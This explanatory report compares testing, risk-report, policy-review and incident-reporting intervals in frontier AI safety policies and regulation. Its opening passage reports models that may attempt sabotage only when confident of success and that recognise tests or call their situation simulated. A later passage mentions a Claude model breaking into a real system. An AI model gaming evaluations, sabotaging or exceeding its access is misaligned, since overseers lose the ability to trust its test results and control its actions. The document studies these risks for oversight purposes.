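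A good result in a replay is weaker evidence than a bad one. UK AISI notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its tests might not catch such a model. A bad result deserves attention even when the model has written that the situation is simulated, because Mythos 5 also wrote that a real person was simulated.

A company can check whether training has taught the agent to pass particular tests by keeping some tests out of training and away from the engineers who adjust the agent. If the agent does much better on the familiar tests than on equally hard ones it has never seen, the familiar results are probably too optimistic. Equal scores don't rule out that the agent recognises tests, because an agent that recognises their general style will recognise the new ones too. The held-back tests should therefore come from different authors and use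 different tools and formats. Once a test's result has led to a change in training, the test is no longer independent and should be replaced.

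## How often developers and regulators require testing

Companies that train the most capable AI models now follow published rules on when to test a model, update a report on its risks, review the company's safety policy, and tell the authorities about an incident. These activities are easy to confuse, but a company that updates a risk report every six months may test its models more often than that, or may have tested them only once.

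### The rules in December 2026

Three leading developers publish their own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, effective July 8, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, and OpenAI also has a voluntary policy called the Preparedness Framework. In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California has a law called SB 53.

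| Rules | Testing a model | Updating a risk report | Reviewing the policy | Reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fixed interval | Every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for riskier new models | Outside check of procedures about once a year | No deadline for telling outsiders |
| OpenAI | Before release, with optional lighter tests at trigger points | Decision every six months on whether to update | At least every 12 months | Whatever the law requires |
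| Google DeepMind | Before first external release, with a check after later training | No fixed interval | At least once a year | No deadline |
| EU Code | Full assessment before release, lighter tests at trigger points | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Every 12 months | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | No fixed interval | At release, plus a summary of risks from internal use every three months by default | At least once a year | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

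Some developers set no times for testing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies. Nine of the policies covered the timing or frequency of evaluations, but those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not.

### Testing a model

Release is the main trigger for a full test. Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, though it may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those limited to a few trusted testers. When it later finishes another round of post-training, it checks whether the new version is materially more capable. It repeats the full assessment only if the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

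Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below the capability levels it considers dangerous. A model that crosses one might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or move the threshold. This is more flexible than a fixed interval, but it works only if the company can forecast how fast its models will improve.

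The EU Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and lighter evaluations at trigger points before and after that. Developers can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, or the tools a model can use, but they have to justify their choice.

OpenAI gives two examples of trigger points: the release of an updated model, and reason to believe a model's risks have changed. Neither would reveal an unsuspected fault in a model that has not been updated. A time-based trigger would, and the Code permits but does not require one. OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run the lighter tests.

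### Updating a risk report

Anthropic's Risk Reports describe the dangers of its models, the safeguards against them, and its reasons for continuing. Each report covers the models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this allowance in July 2026 so that staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice.

If reports come out every six months with a 30-day lag, the published information is about four months old on average and seven months old just before the next report, according to the age formulas. If they come out every three months with the same lag, the average is two and a half months and the peak is four months.

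Two extra rules cover new models between reports. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. A slow internal assessment therefore postpones the deadline.

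Measure 7.6 of the EU Code requires a developer to update its report to the EU's AI Office when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months.

OpenAI's version of the six-month rule is a decision on whether to update. It lists three reasons not to, which closely follow the exceptions in the Code:

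- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- A more capable model will come out within a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

The first exception is weaker than it looks because users can find ways to get more out of an unchanged model. OpenAI itself treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. A developer should therefore retest the old model with the newest tools and prompting methods before using this exception.

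California requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer gives the state in writing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports as broadly consistent with what these summaries should contain.

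### Reviewing the policy

A yearly policy review can show that a company tests too rarely or ignores its own rules, but it does not involve testing any model. Policies also change more often than once a year. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its own published framework. This makes a voluntary testing interval enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to keep the interval vague, since a promise of "periodic" tests is much harder to break than a promise of tests every 90 days. Anthropic keeps the framework that meets its legal duties separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the law does not necessarily bind it to everything in that policy.

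### Reporting an incident

Deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter. Under the EU Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires a yearly review of the developer's safety framework.

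These deadlines run from when the developer learns of or confirms the incident, so they do not shorten the delay in detecting it. One of the cases in which a Claude model broke into a real system happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, so a 15-day deadline would have started then.

Suppose only an audit held every six months can reveal a fault, and the developer then takes the full 15 days allowed to report it. On average, the authorities would learn of the fault 106 days after it starts. Cutting the reporting deadline to three days would reduce this to 94 days, while keeping the 15-day deadline but auditing every three months would reduce it to 61 days.

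Developers can also disclose a danger before any harm occurs. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest risk level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests.

### What happened to the compute triggers

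The first company policies tied tests to growth in effective compute. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase, even if it occurred partway through training. It also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

Anthropic designed these tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, with a safety buffer equal to sixfold growth in compute. The buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could continue while the tests ran. If a model reaches the warning level just after passing a test, it will have used four times as much compute by the next one, and compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous. If training uses compute at a steady rate and the next test falls on day 40, the company has until day 60 to get the result,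 but only until day 15 if the test falls on day 10.

The other two companies set different compute thresholds for testing. OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework as a beta version that December, and it called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* objected that this was an aim, not a commitment, and that the framework did not cover evaluations during deployment.

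Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that pace, it doubles in 3.8 months, quadruples in 7.6 and grows sixfold in 9.8. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the three-month rule would therefore usually have applied before their compute triggers. Those triggers mattered mostly within a large training run, when compute can quadruple in days.

#### Anthropic: from three months to six, then to reports

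In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. It also dropped its fixed sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had two stages of testing. A quick assessment checked whether a model was at least four times ahead in effective compute, or whether six months of other improvements had accumulated. If either was true, a comprehensive assessment followed, ideally within about a month. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no good way to measure the effect of those improvements.

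Fewer, better tests find faults sooner only if the improvement makes up for the longer wait between tests. If six-monthly tests find every fault, a fault goes undetected for three months on average. Quarterly tests match that average if each has an independent two-thirds chance of finding a given fault. The change to six-monthly tests was an improvement only if the rushed quarterly tests would have had a lower chance than that. If the rushed tests always missed the same faults, the case for thorough ones is stronger.

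In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced this system with Risk Reports. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests for biological risk, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the quick tests could not show that the risk was high either. Slower studies, such as a large laboratory trial, took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

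The rewrite also removed the commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that if one company paused, the least careful developers could be left to set the pace. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also gave another reason. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. An audit can be less reliable when the auditor stands to lose money because of the result.

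Critics focused on the broken commitment. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that many people had relied on the old promises to make important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had said it might. Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably, mainly because they think the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals make Anthropic more transparent. They still worry that Anthropic judges its own progress, since the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

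#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind: from compute to judgement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the rule that a twofold increase in compute triggers testing. The company said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models frequently without major training runs, and had built more automated tests to keep up. This is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, but OpenAI could have kept the compute trigger alongside others.

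*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework again, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes stronger monitoring after the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results.

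Google DeepMind's current framework uses alert thresholds and checks after post-training instead of the sixfold and three-month figures. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the latest version as an improvement that still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### How much changes in six months

One measure of progress is METR's *time horizon*: the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In early 2025, METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it put the doubling time at about 4.3 months for models released since 2023. If the doubling time is *m* months, the growth over six months is

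$$2^{6/m}$$

| Doubling time | Growth over 3 months | Growth over 6 months | Growth over 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 4.3 months | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 3 months | 2-fold | 4-fold | 5-fold |

The last column corresponds to the oldest that information can get under Anthropic's reporting rule. At the January 2026 rate, a report on models that can do two-hour tasks would remain the latest until models could do six-hour tasks, unless Anthropic published an extra analysis first. The rules for new models therefore matter more than the regular schedule.

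The rate of silent changes is a better guide to how fast a report on one fixed model goes out of date than the time horizon, which compares successive models. At the rates in the two studies of hosted models, an endpoint would have about 0.4 to 1.2 suspected changes in six months, many of them harmless.

Six months is also long compared with how long known faults in deployed products have lasted. A test on one random day in each half-year would have had a 19% chance of falling within the longest of the three Claude Code faults of spring 2026, and a 2% chance for the shortest. Risk reports are not meant to catch ordinary quality problems like these, but a dangerous fault could be just as brief.

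### When a six-month interval makes sense

By the square-root rule, six months (182.5 days) is the best interval when

$$\lambda d = \frac{2c}{182.5^2}$$

The table shows how much damage a fault would have to do each day to make six months the right interval between assessments, assuming a comprehensive assessment costs $1 million.

| New faults that only the assessment would reveal | Daily damage at which six months is best |
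|---|---|
| One every two years | $43,800 |
| One a year | $21,900 |
| One every 200 days | $12,000 |
| One every 50 days | $3,000 |

If the assessment costs $5 million, the damage figures are five times as high. With one fault a year, the best interval is six months if a fault does as much damage in 46 days as one assessment costs. If an assessment costs $1 million and a fault does $1 million of damage a day, the best interval is 27 days, and assessing every six months would make the total cost of assessments and damage about 3.5 times as high.

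The damage from a dangerous capability is harder to estimate in dollars because the capability causes no damage on most days. OpenAI's framework defines an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. Suppose we count only the financial loss and assume that a company develops one undetected dangerous capability a year. If each such capability has about a 0.8% chance per year of leading to a $1 billion incident, the best interval between tests is six months. If the chance is 8%, the best interval is 58 days.

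This calculation assumes that the assessment never misses the capability and that finding it removes the danger. It also leaves out anything that tests before release would catch. A six-monthly assessment may have few faults left to find at a company that releases new models often and tests each one thoroughly, but many at a company that uses a model internally for months before testing it.

None of the three current company frameworks explains its intervals this way. Anthropic came closest in its older policies. Its 2023 buffer linked the interval to the time needed for testing, and in its 2024 change it weighed frequency against quality, but without figures. Published costs are also rare, though Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. If developers published what a full assessment costs and how many faults each one found, outsiders could estimate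 whether six months is too long.
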